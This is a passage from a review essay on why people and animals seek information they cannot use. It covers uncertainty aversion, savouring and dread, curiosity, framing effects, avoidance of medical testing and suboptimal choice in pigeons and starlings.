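$$k\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H_t \;=\; kTH_0 \;-\; k\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)\,(H_{t-1}-H_t)$$

The left side is the total penalty. The right side is an amount the player cannot change, minus a bonus for each bit multiplied by the number of steps left. Someone who hates doubt and someone who loves early information will therefore make the same choices, and an observer could not tell them apart from any number of rounds of this game.

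One result does not fit well with a penalty for doubt. If each second of doubt is unpleasant, people should want information more when the cards turn over slowly, because the doubt lasts longer. In the second card experiment, they wanted it slightly less. The published model measures delay in cards, not seconds, so it cannot reproduce this result. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount information that comes later, but adding discounting to the model did not improve the fit for most players. The effect of slower cards was small and may not replicate.

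### Savouring good news and dreading bad

Waiting can be pleasant. The economist George Loewenstein found in 1987 that people would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than in one, apparently because they would enjoy looking forward to it. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid one in three days. Such feelings, whether savouring a good prospect or dreading a bad one, are called *anticipatory utility*.

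Savouring alone does not explain why people want to know early. Someone with a 50% chance of winning a prize who finds out early can savour the whole prize half the time and has nothing to savour the other half, whereas without looking they can savour a 50% chance every time. If savouring is proportional to the chance of winning, they savour the same amount on average either way.

Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that surprise makes the difference. In their model, the value $Q$ of a signal about a coming reward is

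$$Q = \eta\,A + R, \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward itself and $A$ is all the savouring between the signal and the reward. The weight on savouring, $\eta$, grows with the size of the *prediction error* $\delta$, which is the difference between what the signal reveals and what the person expected. A player with an even chance of winning gets a pleasant surprise from a winning signal, and so enjoys the wait more than someone who knew all along that they would win.

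This helps explain some odd behaviour in pigeons. When the wait for food is long enough, many pigeons prefer a 50% chance of food, with a light that shows whether it is coming, to certain food. Some peck excitedly after the light that signals food but stay fairly quiet when food is certain. If pigeons were simply seeking bits of information, their preference would not depend on the length of the wait.

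The model predicts that people, too, will want advance news more when they have longer to enjoy it. Iigaya and colleagues first tested this with 14 heterosexual men, using erotic pictures as the reward because people can enjoy a picture the moment it appears, which they can't do with money. Each man chose between an option that immediately showed whether a picture was coming and one where he found out only after the wait. Both gave a picture half the time. With waits of 2.5 and 7.5 seconds the men showed no clear preference, but with 20 and 40 seconds they preferred to know immediately. A second experiment with 31 men mixed the waits at random and found the same pattern, with no clear preference at 10 seconds or less.

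Information was free in both experiments, so they do not show that people would pay more for it when the wait is longer. They also do not show that savouring is the cause, because a longer wait means more time in doubt, and a dislike of uncertainty predicts the same increase. In the data from the 14 men, the boosted model scored 2,583 (lower is better), much better than savouring without a boost at 2,659, but a simple learning model with no savouring came closer, at 2,598.

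Bad news is a problem for this account because a signal that no picture is coming is also a surprise, which boosts dread in the model. When the researchers fitted the model, a missing picture was about as unpleasant as a picture was pleasant. In the fitted model, the men still gained overall by looking, because savouring built up over a long wait while dread was concentrated in the last few seconds.

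Recent evidence suggests that dread is usually much stronger than that. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) used a British survey that asked 13,969 people each year how they felt and whether they expected to be better or worse off a year later. In years when people expected to be worse off, their well-being was 0.58 points lower on a 36-point scale. When they expected to be better off, it was only 0.09 points higher, so dread had about six times the effect of savouring. Past losses had only about twice the effect of past gains. However, people may expect the worst because they already feel low, and a year of money worries is very different from 40 seconds without a picture. Still, if dread is normally so much stronger, boosting both feelings should often make people prefer not to know.

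Dawson and Johnson argue that dread makes people impatient. In one of their examples, a coin toss to win or lose $100 will be settled after three periods. Someone who dislikes losses twice as much as they like gains, and for whom dread is twice as powerful as savouring, would accept a possible gain of $55 instead of $100, with the same possible loss, to have the toss settled and paid immediately. This gives them a reason to end the wait, but not necessarily to learn the result while they are still waiting for payment. If the payment date is fixed, a person who gets bad news early dreads a certain loss for the rest of the wait, instead of a 50% chance of one. In the simplest version of the model, where feelings are proportional to probabilities, this extra dread exactly cancels the benefit of early good news. The survey did not test whether people who feel more dread seek more information.

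### Questions that stay on the mind

Many people want to know things that are neither good nor bad news, such as the answer to a riddle. Loewenstein suggested in 1994 that people become curious when they notice an *information gap*, a particular thing they do not know, and that not knowing it bothers them until they find out.

Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, turn this into a formula. They split the desire for an answer into its usefulness, curiosity, and the wish to think about pleasant things and not about unpleasant ones. Curiosity is the improvement in how a person feels when their beliefs change but their attention does not:

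$$D^{C} = \sum_A \pi(A)\,u(\pi^A, w) \;-\; u(\pi, w)$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability the person gives to answer $A$, $\pi^A$ is what they would believe after learning it, and $w$ is how much attention they pay to the question. In the version that Golman and colleagues use, this is the expected fall in uncertainty multiplied by attention. Two questions whose answers carry the same number of bits can therefore arouse very different amounts of curiosity. A football fan may care much more about how a match ends if they have watched it from the start than if they have just switched it on, even when the two matches are equally close.

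The researchers tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people. In two of them, people tried to solve picture puzzles for a $2 bonus and could then click a button to see the answer to the last and hardest puzzle. They were repeatedly asked to click again, up to ten times in one experiment and five in the other, without being told how many clicks it would take. In the other three experiments, people took a test of recognising emotions in faces and could do a dull, unpaid three-minute task to learn their score.

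| What people could learn | People | Groups compared | Effort to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle answer | 838 | Puzzle usually decided the bonus / usually did not | 5.7 / 4.3 clicks |
| Puzzle answer | 157 | Offer straight away / next day | 4.3 / 3.2 clicks |
| Test score | 470 | Bonus of $1 / 5 cents for doing well | 47% / 34% started the task |
| Test score | 398 | Offer within 15 minutes / after a day | 46% / 37% started the task |
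| Test score | 498 | Easy test / hard test | 63% / 50% started the task |

The click counts cover only people who had failed to solve the puzzle. In the first experiment, 93% of them clicked at least once. Savouring and dread can hardly explain that, because these people already knew they had lost the bonus. A plain reward for information can't explain the differences between groups either, since everyone was missing the same answer. People wanted the answer more when it seemed to matter more or when the question was fresher in their minds, as the theory predicts.

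Some results are less convincing than others. When people could learn their test score, the difference between an early and a late offer could have been chance. The difference was clearer among those who responded within an hour of the email (30% against 19%), but the researchers had to choose the one-hour cut-off. In the first puzzle experiment, people in the group that clicked more had typically missed the bonus by a single puzzle, so they may have been annoyed about the near miss.

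The bonus experiment gives better evidence on this point. Everyone was going to learn whether they had won the bonus, and the extra task revealed only their exact score. People were still keener to see their score when the bonus was larger. Gratitude for higher pay does not explain this, because a group with the small bonus and a higher fixed payment was no keener than the other small-bonus participants.

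### The pull of a pleasant surprise

In Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, the aim is to explain how people and machines choose their goals, and information seeking is one application. Gershman proposes that people pursue *expected prediction error*, meaning that they look for situations that will turn out better than they currently expect. The prediction error at each step is the reward received, plus the new estimate of what is to come, minus the old estimate. Added up over time, with discounting, the estimates in the middle cancel, leaving

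$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the true value of the person's situation and $\hat V(s)$ is their own estimate of it. If they are too pessimistic, $U$ is positive and pleasant surprises lie ahead, so they should look for news. If they are too optimistic, $U$ is negative and they should avoid it. The account is appealing because it covers both seeking and avoiding information with one quantity. Gershman applies it to the pigeons by suggesting that long waits make them underestimate how good the food will be.

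Because of this cancelling, however, the formula predicts indifference, just as the plain reward for information did. If information cannot change the reward, $V(s)$ and the person's starting estimate are the same whether they look early or late, so $U$ does not change. Gershman argues that people should want pleasant surprises as soon as possible because they discount later ones. But a later surprise is also larger when it arrives, since less discounting remains between it and the reward, and in the formula the two effects cancel exactly. For the formula to predict a preference, people would have to underestimate the informative option in particular, or discount surprises more steeply than rewards.

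Gershman ran no new experiment, but the last of the five experiments by Golman and colleagues offers a little evidence for his account. People who took the easy test underestimated their scores, guessing 69% when the average was 83%, while those who took the hard test overestimated theirs, guessing 59% when the average was 47%. The people who took the easy test were more willing to work to learn their score, as Gershman's account predicts. But they also had better news to look forward to, and before deciding they saw two possible scores, one of them correct, which would have corrected much of their error. A proper test would vary how wrong people's expectations are while keeping the news equally good.

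### Two prizes and one look

Most of these experiments offered a single piece of information, so it is hard to tell what attracted people to it. A better test of the competing accounts let 257 people choose what to learn. In each round, a computer drew a prize from each of two lotteries and added them together. The player could see either prize, but not both, and the choice had no effect on the winnings. At the end, the player received the total from one round picked at random.

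The lotteries differed in their average prize and in how widely the prizes were spread. For example, one might pay between 160 and 280 points and the other between 280 and 320. A player who wants to know the total as accurately as possible should look at the first lottery, because the unseen prize can then vary by only 40 points instead of 120. The averages don't affect this choice. The Kreps–Porteus formula and the boosted savouring model both predict that people who want early news will always look at the lottery with the wider spread.

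The experimenters estimated two numbers for each player from 90 such choices:

$$P(\text{look at the wider lottery}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(w_{\text{var}} + w_{\text{EV}}\,\Delta)\big)}$$

$w_{\text{var}}$ is the attraction of the lottery with the more uncertain prize, and $w_{\text{EV}}$ is the attraction of the one with the higher average. $\Delta$ is the wider lottery's average minus the other's, in units of 90 points. The medians across players were 1.53 for $w_{\text{var}}$ and 3.32 for $w_{\text{EV}}$. A player with these values would look at the wider lottery 82% of the time if the averages were equal, but 14% of the time if its average were 90 points lower.

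About 71% of players clearly preferred the more uncertain prize, 72% clearly preferred the better one, and 49% had both preferences. Only 17% behaved as the two older models predict for people who like early news, choosing the more uncertain prize regardless of the averages. The experimenters concluded that people savour each part of their winnings separately, and that they savour a guaranteed prize more than in proportion to its probability. If a guaranteed 300 points is more than five times as enjoyable to think about as a one-in-five chance of 300, it is worth making the best prize certain.

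The experiment also had a version with losses, which 140 of the players completed. On average, they preferred to look at losses that were more uncertain and losses that were smaller, so they were not simply drawn to the biggest number on the screen. But the preference for seeing the better outcome was weaker than with gains, and it disappeared among players who played the loss version first. Players who cared about uncertainty with gains tended to care about it with losses too (a correlation of 0.65).

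These results are even stronger evidence against a plain reward for information. Every lottery had five equally likely prizes, so learning the outcome of either one always gave 2.3 bits. The lotteries differed in how much money depended on the outcome. Players looking at a bar on a screen may not have thought of it as five separate amounts, but Bode's coin flips support the same conclusion. Learning the hidden result always gave one bit, yet people accepted more pain to learn it when more money was at stake.

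The theory of Golman and colleagues can accommodate both attractions, since a wide spread makes a question more important and a good prize is more pleasant to think about. The experiment did not test that theory directly, and because looking was free, even a slight inclination could decide a choice. But the experiment does show that people can have more than one reason for wanting the same useless fact, and that the mix of reasons varies from person to person.

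### Would anything else do as well as the answer?

If someone wants information only for a feeling, another source of the same feeling should satisfy them. In the savouring model, a convincing lie would work, because a player who wrongly believed they had won would enjoy the rest of the wait just as much, at least until the result appeared. This player wants a pleasant wait, so their preference for information is instrumental. It is also instrumental in Gershman's account, in which people pursue surprises that are better than they expected, and in the case of dread, which a person could also escape by having the event over with.

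If people with an information gap only want relief from it, forgetting the question would work as well as learning the answer. In Golman and colleagues' formula, curiosity falls to zero when either uncertainty or attention does. In the second puzzle experiment, 64% of people who had just failed the puzzle clicked through to the answer, compared with 38% of those who had to wait a day. For many of those who waited, the gap seems to have shrunk without an answer. That doesn't prove that they only wanted relief, because people can also lose interest in things they want for their own sake.

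The uncertainty penalty could reflect a wish to escape an unpleasant state of doubt or a wish to know the outcome soon. Both readings predict the same choices in the card game, but they would predict different choices if players could sleep or be distracted during the 18-second wait. A player who only wanted to escape doubt would find sleeping as good as watching the cards, while a player who wanted to know would prefer to watch. None of these experiments offered that choice. The Kreps–Porteus formula cannot settle the question, because it describes a preference about timing but does not explain where that preference comes from.

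Only theories that treat learning itself as rewarding clearly imply that knowledge is what people want. Bennett and colleagues mention several such theories, in which people benefit from a more accurate picture of the world even when they have no use for it. The simplest version, which assigns the same reward to every bit of information, fails to explain choices in the card game and does a poor job of explaining those involving the two prizes. But people who value knowledge for its own sake may care most about knowing the things that affect them, and want to know those things soon. Such a preference would be terminal, and it would explain most of the choices described here about as well as a wish for relief or a pleasant wait.

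## Does the preference survive a change of wording or of stakes?

People who want to know a result for its own sake should still want to know it when an experimenter describes the same choice in different words. People who want the result for the feeling it brings should too, unless the new wording changes that feeling. A preference that reverses with the wording is therefore bad evidence that people value knowledge for its own sake. They might want a feeling that the wording affects, or they might have no settled preference.

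### One lottery, two descriptions

In a lottery with an even chance of a prize, an experimenter could describe early news as coming from an *information source*. Under this description, a computer has already determined whether the player won and will now show a coloured ball. Losers always see black, while winners see red half the time. A red ball means the player has won, and a black one lowers the chance of having won to one in three.

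The experimenter could instead describe a *two-stage lottery*, in which nothing is settled yet. A first draw gives the player a 25% chance of a ticket that is sure to win and a 75% chance of a ticket that wins one time in three. A second draw then decides whether the ticket wins.

In both cases, the player's chance of winning the prize rises from 50% to 100% a quarter of the time and otherwise falls to 33%. A theory in which people care only about the prize and their changing chances of getting it, such as the Kreps–Porteus formula, must therefore predict the same choice under both descriptions.

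*Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (Nielsen, 2020) found that people's preferences depended on whether the choice was presented as an information source or a two-stage lottery. Participants could choose to learn the outcome early, late or bit by bit, among other options. With an information source, they preferred to learn sooner and would pay to do so. With a two-stage lottery, they preferred to learn later and would pay to avoid the information. Indifference cannot explain this result, because people were willing to pay in both cases.

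However, the two versions differed in more than wording. In the summary of a talk for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, Nielsen explains that the outcome already existed in one version and came about later in the other. A person might reasonably want to know how yesterday's match ended without wanting today's match cut short by a coin toss. Nielsen's participants might likewise have had a consistent preference for learning facts that already exist.

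Diecidue, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and skewness of information revelation*, tested this explanation in the first of three experiments and found that whether the outcome was already fixed did not account for differences in when people wanted to learn it. In their largest experiment, people preferred early information under both descriptions, so Nielsen's reversal did not reappear.

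Nielsen's participants chose from a range of options, so they had to weigh several features of the news against one another, while Diecidue and colleagues offered two options at a time. Their largest experiment also had three possible outcomes instead of two. These differences might matter if people rely more on the wording when a choice is complicated, but that is a guess. The preference for early news from an information source appears in both sets of experiments and seems fairly reliable, much more so than the preference for delay in a two-stage lottery.

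The wording still mattered to the people Diecidue and colleagues studied. When the news came in stages, people who saw the choice described as an information source strictly preferred *positively skewed* news, where good news is rare but very reliable when it comes. Those who saw it described as a two-stage lottery preferred an even balance. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond report in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* that Nielsen also found a preference for positive skew that disappeared with two-stage lotteries. So Nielsen and Diecidue's group disagree about whether the description changes when people want to know, but agree that it changes what sort of news they want.

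Describing the same payoffs as gains or losses may also have an effect. In *Information preferences and reference points*, Peter and van Oldeniel (2023) entered students in two identical lotteries. Some could win €4 or €22 in each. Others started with €52 and could lose €22 or €4 in each, so the possible final sums were the same. The students chose between hearing both results together the next day and hearing one result on each of the next two days. Of those who could win money, 41% chose to hear both together, compared with about 55% of those who could lose it. This is weak evidence that wording changed the preference for separate results, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

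### Less information at a higher price

Masatlioglu and colleagues studied positive skew with 700 people at the University of Michigan. Each had an even chance of winning $10, depending on a die that the experimenter had rolled and hidden under a cup. During the half hour or so before the cup came off, participants chose between two sources of clues. The screen showed what their chances of winning would be after each clue, so they did not have to calculate them.

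Here are the results for groups that could choose between some news and a worthless clue. The premium is the average compensation people wanted for giving up the news, with negative amounts for those who preferred the worthless clue. The values in the bits column come from applying the entropy formula to each source.

| News on offer | Bits | Chose the news | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full result | 1 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
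| Rare but certain good news | 0.31 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Balanced, uncertain news | 0.26 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Rare but certain bad news | 0.31 | 72% | 11.3 cents |

The source of rare good news is the one with the red and black balls described earlier. People valued the full result less than a third as much as this source, even though the full result includes everything the source could reveal and more. They valued the source of rare bad news less than half as much as the source of rare good news, although both carry exactly the same number of bits. When another group chose directly between these two sources, 79% chose the source of rare good news.

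Part of the reason is that 30% of people turned down the full result, and their negative premiums pull down the average. Only 13% turned down the rare good news. A player who sees the full result has an even chance of spending half an hour knowing that they lost, while one who sees a black ball is a little disappointed but can still hope.

In a second experiment, Masatlioglu and colleagues gave the same 250 people several of these choices. Those who had refused the full result chose rare good news over rare bad news more often than everyone else did (81% against 63%). The experimenters also offered 54 of those who had refused a choice between a balanced source and a positively skewed one that revealed more. A person who simply dislikes information should take the source that reveals less, but only 44% did. The group is too small for this to be conclusive, but many of them seem to have been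 avoiding bad news rather than information in general.

### The thrill of a slow reveal

People do not always prefer rare good news, though. In Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, 125 students at the University of Maryland each picked one of three boxes. In one version, one box held $10, and in another, two boxes held $10 each. Students could have their own box opened straight away, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart.

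With one prize, opening another box first either reveals the prize, so the player has lost, or raises the player's chances from one in three to one in two. The Michigan participants liked this kind of partial clue, which gives rare but certain bad news, the least. Yet among players with a preference, 61% chose the slow reveal. With two prizes, opening another box first either guarantees a win or lowers the chances from two in three to one in two, and only 41% chose the slow reveal. When all the boxes opened together, about 65% wanted them opened at the start of a two-minute wait rather than the end, regardless of the number of prizes.

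Gul and colleagues explain this by supposing that people give extra weight to the highest and lowest points of their hopes. If $\alpha_t$ is the chance of winning at time $t$, the simplest version of their formula values a sequence of $N$ such chances at

$$w = \frac{1-\theta_h-\theta_\ell}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\alpha_t \;+\; \theta_h\,\max_t \alpha_t \;+\; \theta_\ell\,\min_t \alpha_t$$

With one prize, the slow reveal raises the average peak from 0.56 to 0.61, because some players who eventually lose have a 50% chance of winning for a while. It doesn't change the average low point, so a player with a positive $\theta_h$, who enjoys having high hopes even if they lose, will choose the slow reveal. With two prizes, the slow reveal lowers the average low point from 0.44 to 0.39 and doesn't change the average peak, so a player with a positive $\theta_\ell$ will avoid it.

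But a player with both weights positive should also prefer rare bad news in the Michigan game. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that, in this simple version, people prefer rare good news only if the two weights add up to zero or less. The majority choices in Maryland and Michigan therefore point to different weights. The games differ in several ways, including the starting odds, and the Maryland players were choosing between a slow reveal and an immediate one, not between good news and bad. The claim that people like rare good news is clearly too simple, though a more complicated formula might cover both games.

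It is also unclear how much people like gradual news in general. Nielsen found no aversion to it under either description. But Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, found that most students strictly preferred to learn everything at once when they knew the odds, whether their chance of winning was 10%, 50% or 90%. In most of those lotteries the interim news changed the odds only slightly, so it may not have been very thrilling.

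### Sixty credits, or a 60% chance of a hundred

*The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter, 2024) reports an even plainer reversal. The 200 participants saw three cards, marked for example 40, 60 and 80. The computer would remove two at random, and the last one would set the payoff. Participants could have both removed at once or one at a time, 15 seconds apart. In some rounds the numbers were credits worth 12.5 cents each, and in others they were percentage chances of winning 100 credits.

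People chose to remove the cards one at a time in 76% of the rounds with credits, but in only 44% of the rounds with percentages. Some 43% of participants reversed their preference between the two, mostly choosing to remove the cards one at a time for credits and both at once for percentages. How often a person chose to remove them one at a time for credits only weakly predicted how often they did so for percentages (a correlation of 0.17). When the researchers presented the cards as losses, more people wanted both removed at once, but the gap between credits and percentages remained.

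Most people would rather have 60 credits for certain than a 60% chance of 100 credits. That might make a preference weaker when the reward is a percentage chance of winning credits, but the standard theories do not predict that it will reverse.

Lee and colleagues propose that people care about the process that will determine their payoff. They call this *process utility*. Cards of 40, 60 and 80 average 60. Removing one leaves a pair that averages 50, 60 or 70, and the best pair is 60 and 80. On this account, players go slowly when the best lottery they could face next looks much better than the present one, because they hope to reach it. In a further experiment, people saw bigger differences between the sums of money than between the percentages, which would explain why they cared more about the process when the cards showed money. In the main experiment, people also chose the slow reveal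 more often as the numbers on the cards spread further apart, especially with credits. In a version with four cards, people who saw the best card removed first became more likely to want to finish quickly.

On this account, the wait itself hardly matters. People are choosing which lottery they want to play, and information is almost a by-product.

### When people would rather not know

Laboratory prizes are small, and a player who declines early news usually hears the result within the hour. Medical news can be far worse, and far more people turn it down. In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein write that Sharot, when pregnant, agreed at once to a broad test of her unborn child's genes, though she had no idea what she would do with the results. They note that many other parents-to-be do not want such information. Zarate-Pina cites a 1996 study that offered free test results to people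 with a family history of breast and ovarian cancer. Only 43% asked to see them.

Sharot and Sunstein suggest that people weigh how information would make them feel, whether they could use it, and how much it would help them understand themselves and the world. They give the example of Sunstein's parents. When doctors found that his father had a fatal brain tumour, his mother told her husband that he only had headaches. She apparently judged that the truth would make him miserable and that he could do nothing with it.

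Testing for Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, is close to a real-life version of the laboratory lottery. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. A clearly positive result means that a person will develop the disease if they live long enough, and a normal result means that they will not (*Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, 2018). Only about 15 to 26% of people at risk take the test, according to *It's being part of the big picture* (2020), a study of volunteers in Huntington's research. By comparison, 70% in the Michigan laboratory wanted the full result of a lottery with the same odds.

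The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* (2024) attributes the low uptake of testing mainly to the lack of any treatment that changes the course of the disease. But a lack of uses should make people indifferent to the result, not averse to it, and the result does have uses, such as in deciding whether to have children. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists fear of a bad result and worry about the effect on one's children among the reasons for declining, and a wish to end uncertainty and plan ahead among the reasons for accepting. Testing also has drawbacks besides bad news. In Britain it usually takes several consultations, and insurers may ask about the result when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover. Many people seem to refuse out of fear, though these drawbacks probably explain some refusals.

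Sometimes nearly everyone would rather not know. Scientific American's *Why Do People Avoid Facts That Could Help Them?* describes a study of more than 2,000 people in Germany and Spain, 90% of whom would not want to find out when their partner would die.

The kind of news also matters. Masatlioglu and colleagues asked 626 Americans aged 40 or over about hypothetical tests for genes that affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Of those who did not want to know their exact combination of genes, 19% would take a test that looked only for a protective gene, but just 4% would take one that looked only for a harmful gene. The harmful-gene test is probably more useful for planning, so usefulness cannot explain the difference.

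### A finer taste, or a preference made on the spot?

People may have stable tastes for something more specific than information. They may like certain good news, enjoy hope, and hate having bad news confirmed. That would explain why some people who refuse a full result will accept a chance of good news, both in the laboratory and in the Alzheimer's survey. It also fits the evidence that individuals are somewhat consistent. In the second Michigan experiment, 121 people said whether they wanted a full result and whether they wanted a weak, balanced clue. About 75% answered both questions the same way, compared with the 64% or so expected if the answers were unrelated. That baseline is high because most people wanted both. A person's answer to one question therefore helped to predict their answer to the other, but only modestly.

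Alternatively, people may start without much of a preference and build one from whatever the description brings to mind. The word "lottery" might make them think of suspense, and the word "information" might make them think of being well informed. This would explain why a taste for rare good news can vanish when an information source is presented as a two-stage lottery with the same odds, and why so many people reversed their preference when credits became percentages. Most people may build the same preference from the same words, which would produce reliable results as long as experimenters kept using those words.

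A defender of stable tastes can reply that the description is part of what people care about. This is partly reasonable, since watching a draw may be more exciting than hearing about one. But if every change of wording counts as a new thing to want, the theory cannot predict choices in untested situations. A better test would show people both descriptions side by side, explain that the odds match, and ask whether they still want to choose differently. People who then make their choices consistent probably never had a taste for the difference.

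A more specific preference seems to explain choices between information sources more naturally than a preference formed on the spot, because several experiments found the same liking for early news and for rare good news, though the Maryland boxes are an exception. For the reversals between credits and percentages, a preference formed on the spot is at least as plausible an explanation.

A single number for how much a person values information would mislead. If tastes are stable but specific, a person needs several numbers, such as one for certain good news and another for certain bad news, and those numbers should carry over to new situations of the same kind. If people instead build the preference from the description, any number depends on both the person and the wording. Repeating the measurement with the same wording would make the number more precise, but it would still poorly predict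 what the person would choose under a different description.

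## Could the information be useful after all?

The experiments ruled out uses within the task, but the information may still have been useful outside it. Or looking may be a habit that is usually useful in other situations.

### Knowing what to plan for

Pierson and Goodman asked people to imagine spending an hour in a locked room, with some chance of winning or losing money when they came out. They could learn the outcome at the start of the hour. Standard theory predicts that they won't care whether they learn it early, because they can't spend a prize or do anything about a loss while they're in the room. But a person who knows that $1,000 is coming can spend the hour deciding what to do with it, and a person who knows that nothing is coming can skip the effort of planning and think about something else.

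Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, use a simplified version of this model. A person can pay to find out and then plan only if the event is coming, plan without finding out, or put the whole matter out of their mind. The value of each option, and of the information (VOI), is

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{info}} &= p\,(s\,U_{\text{outcome}} - C_{\text{plan}}) - C_{\text{info}}\,c\\
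U_{\text{plan}} &= p\,s\,U_{\text{outcome}} - C_{\text{plan}}\\
\text{VOI} &= U_{\text{info}} - \max(U_{\text{plan}},\,U_{\text{leisure}})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the event, $U_{\text{outcome}}$ is the benefit of having planned for it if it happens, and $C_{\text{plan}}$ is the effort of planning. The price of the information is $c$, and $C_{\text{info}}$ measures how much the person minds paying it. The factor $s$ lets gains and losses count differently, and $U_{\text{leisure}}$ is the value of not thinking about the event.

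In Bari and Gershman's example, having a plan is worth 1.5, planning costs 0.8, the information costs 0.1, leisure is worth 0.25, and $s$ and $c$ are both 1:

| Chance of the event | Find out first | Plan anyway | Ignore it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

This person should buy the information only when the chance of the event is between 0.5 and 0.875. Below that range, they do best to ignore the event. Above it, they should plan without paying to find out. At 0.9, for example, finding out would save them a wasted plan only one time in ten, which is worth 0.08, less than the 0.1 the information costs.

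Pierson and Goodman illustrate the two reasons for not buying information with a patient who has a 90% chance of having a deadly cancer. If the patient refuses a free test that would show whether they have it, they probably intend to spend their remaining time on the beach without thinking about the disease. If they refuse a test that costs $100,000, they probably intend to start chemotherapy anyway.

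The model predicts that people who want to plan will want free information more as the event becomes likelier, at least until it is almost certain. If they simply disliked uncertainty, they would want the information most when the chance is 50%, because uncertainty is greatest then. Pierson and Goodman tested the free case on 300 people online, with sums from $10 to $10,000, and found that interest in the information rose with both the probability of the event and the size of the sum. When other participants had to pay to learn about a gain or loss of $1,000, their interest peaked at an intermediate probability and then fell slightly, as the model predicts.

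Bari and Gershman asked 227 people 30 similar questions each, and again people were more willing to pay when the event was more likely. But these people cared more about learning of gains, while Pierson and Goodman's participants cared more about learning of losses. The model can fit either result by adjusting $s$, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The choices in these studies were all hypothetical, so nobody paid or sat in a locked room. Neither pair of researchers measured whether people who learned the result would have used the hour to plan. The model also has enough adjustable parameters to fit many patterns. Bari and Gershman found that people with more physical symptoms of anxiety, such as a hot face, were more willing to pay. Fitting this result required changing four parameters at once, and two of the changes (a smaller benefit from having a plan and more enjoyment of leisure)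 could only have reduced the demand for information.

The option of ignoring the event also has an odd consequence in the example, where a person would refuse even free information if the chance of the event were below about 36%, although Good's proof implies that free information should never hurt. This happens because a person who ignores the event gets 0.25 for leisure, while a person who looks and learns that nothing will happen gets zero. If the second person could also relax for the rest of the hour, they would never have a reason to refuse free information. So refusal in the model depends on the assumption that looking spoils a person's peace of mind even when there turns out to be nothing to think about.

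### Planning for 20 cents

The planning account is plausible for a job interview or a medical test, where a few extra days to prepare could matter a lot. It is much less plausible for the card game by Bennett and colleagues, where players had only 18 seconds to plan for 20 cents. It is hard to think of a plan that would be worth even one cent to those players, or one that would justify the burst of heat that people in a study by Bode and colleagues accepted to learn the result of a coin flip worth about 10 cents.

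A wish to plan doesn't explain which information people prefer, either. Deciding how much to plan is a decision like any other, so Blackwell's theorem applies to it. The full result of a lottery should therefore help a planner at least as much as a partial clue. But the Michigan participants in the experiment by Masatlioglu and colleagues valued rare good news more than three times as highly as the full result.

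Pierson and Goodman have an answer to the first of these problems. People may look because they feel nervous, and need not consciously intend to plan. The nervousness may have evolved because it made people look in situations where planning helped. This defence is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that the information in the card game had a hidden use with the claim that players had a feeling that is useful elsewhere.

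### Birds that give up food for a signal

Animal studies provide the best-developed version of this argument, because some animals give up far more than a few cents' worth of reward for information. In the experiments reported in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings chose between two keys. One gave food 20% of the time, and as soon as a bird pecked it, the key changed to a colour that showed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its colours did not show whether food was coming. In both cases the bird had to wait 10 seconds for the outcome and could do nothing to change it.

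After ten days, six starlings were choosing the informative key 99.9% of the time, and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. They did the same when the researchers cut that key's chance of giving food to 15% and then 10%. At 5%, the birds still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, but they varied so much that this could have been chance. They clearly preferred the other key only when the informative one never gave food.

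The birds understood what the colours meant. When the researchers let them choose directly between colours, in more than 80% of trials they picked the one that meant certain food over those that meant a 50% chance of food. They hardly ever picked the one that meant no food.

Pigeons behave similarly. In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) let them choose between two keys. One always led to a 50% chance of food, and the other led either to a signal for certain food or to a blackout. The pigeons still preferred the second key when the food signal appeared only 12.5% of the time. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds collected an average of about 51 rewards over five sessions when signals announced the outcomes, and about 92 when there were no signals.

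Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this preference would make sense in the wild, where a bird that learns that its prey will escape can stop chasing it. Suppose it takes a predator $s$ seconds to find a prey animal, $t$ seconds to chase it and $h$ seconds to eat it, and that the chase succeeds with probability $p$. If the predator has to finish every chase, its catch per second is on the left. If it can abandon hopeless chases at once, its catch per second is on the right:

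$$\frac{p}{s+t+p\,h} \qquad\qquad \frac{p}{s+p\,t+p\,h}$$

Suppose a chase takes 10 seconds, ignoring the time for searching and eating. A predator that catches one in two of the uninformative prey spends 20 seconds chasing for each catch. A predator that catches one in five of the informative prey spends only 10, because it knows at once which chases are hopeless and can abandon them. The starling in the laboratory chooses as if it could leave when the bad colour appears, even though it can't.

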